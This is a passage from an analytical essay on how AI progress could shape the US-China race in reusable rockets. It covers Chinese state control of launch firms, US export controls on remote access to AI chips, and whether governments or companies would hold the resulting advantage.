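In China, nobody in Musk's position could threaten the government for long. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, the state-owned CASC had 93% of the Chinese launch market in 2025. Private companies also answer to the Communist Party in practice. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

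The Chinese Communist Party could order an AI developer to help a rocket maker, or tell the operators of China's two large satellite constellations to use the same rocket. It could also guarantee a new rocket hundreds of flights, much as Starlink did for Falcon 9. Once China has a dependable reusable rocket, that guarantee would be an advantage because no private investor would have to risk money on uncertain demand.

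So far, the state has not used its power this way. Its constellations are behind schedule, and China still divides its launches among many types of rocket. *Zhuque-3 Y2 landmark recovery test marks China's dual-track reusable rocket development* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, presents this variety as a strength. A CASC subsidiary catches boosters in a net, while LandSpace lands them on legs. Using two methods reduces the risk that both fail, but it also divides the flights between the teams, so each learns more slowly.

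Government orders would probably do little to improve the Chinese space industry's access to AI. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so CASC can already use them without the developers' permission. China's greatest shortages are advanced chips and experience with reusable boosters, and officials can't create either by decree. Fear of the state may also discourage founders from building a company as powerful as SpaceX. State control should therefore do much more to keep a Chinese lead in the government's hands than to create one.

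### Slowing a rival's AI

A government can also protect a lead by holding back another country. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

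The department announced the rule on 15 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that it took effect four days later. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days instead. Either delay is much shorter than the time needed to build a rocket or a chip factory.

Export controls are the job of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that an outside expert had never seen that happen before. The White House evidently does not have to wait for the responsible agency when it cares enough about an issue.

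Policy can loosen just as fast. In January 2026 the same bureau had made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, by reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A company planning a rocket over five years cannot count on chip policy staying the same for that long.

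Slower AI progress would delay China in space, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, China's launch capacity starts doubling every six months once it has AI good enough to run its factories, while America's doubles every twelve. If the rule increased China's lag in AI from seven months to nine, China would match American launch capacity about three months later. If the lag doubled to 14 months, the delay would be about a year. The rule might also backfire over time by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers.

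Export controls can also hold back American companies. If the US government decided that AI had become important enough to rocketry, it could restrict foreign sales of the best models, just as it restricts rocket designs. An AI company would lose customers, but the country would keep its AI lead for longer.

### Who would hold a converted lead?

If an American company had both the best AI and the most rockets, the US government could ground its rockets within a day. But the government could not run them nearly as well without the company's engineers, and it would be reluctant to halt launches while China kept flying. In ordinary times, the company would therefore decide what to build and whose satellites to launch first. In a war or a serious crisis, the government would probably take over those decisions, at least for military launches.

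The government would have more power over the company if a second American company had a dependable reusable rocket, because officials could then punish one supplier without losing access to orbit. The company would gain power if AI made it so rich that it no longer needed government contracts, or if it had factories in space that could keep working without supplies from Earth. A company that outgrew the rest of the world economy, which Davidson considers possible but unlikely, might be able to defy any government, but until then its people, chips and launch pads would all be on some government's territory.
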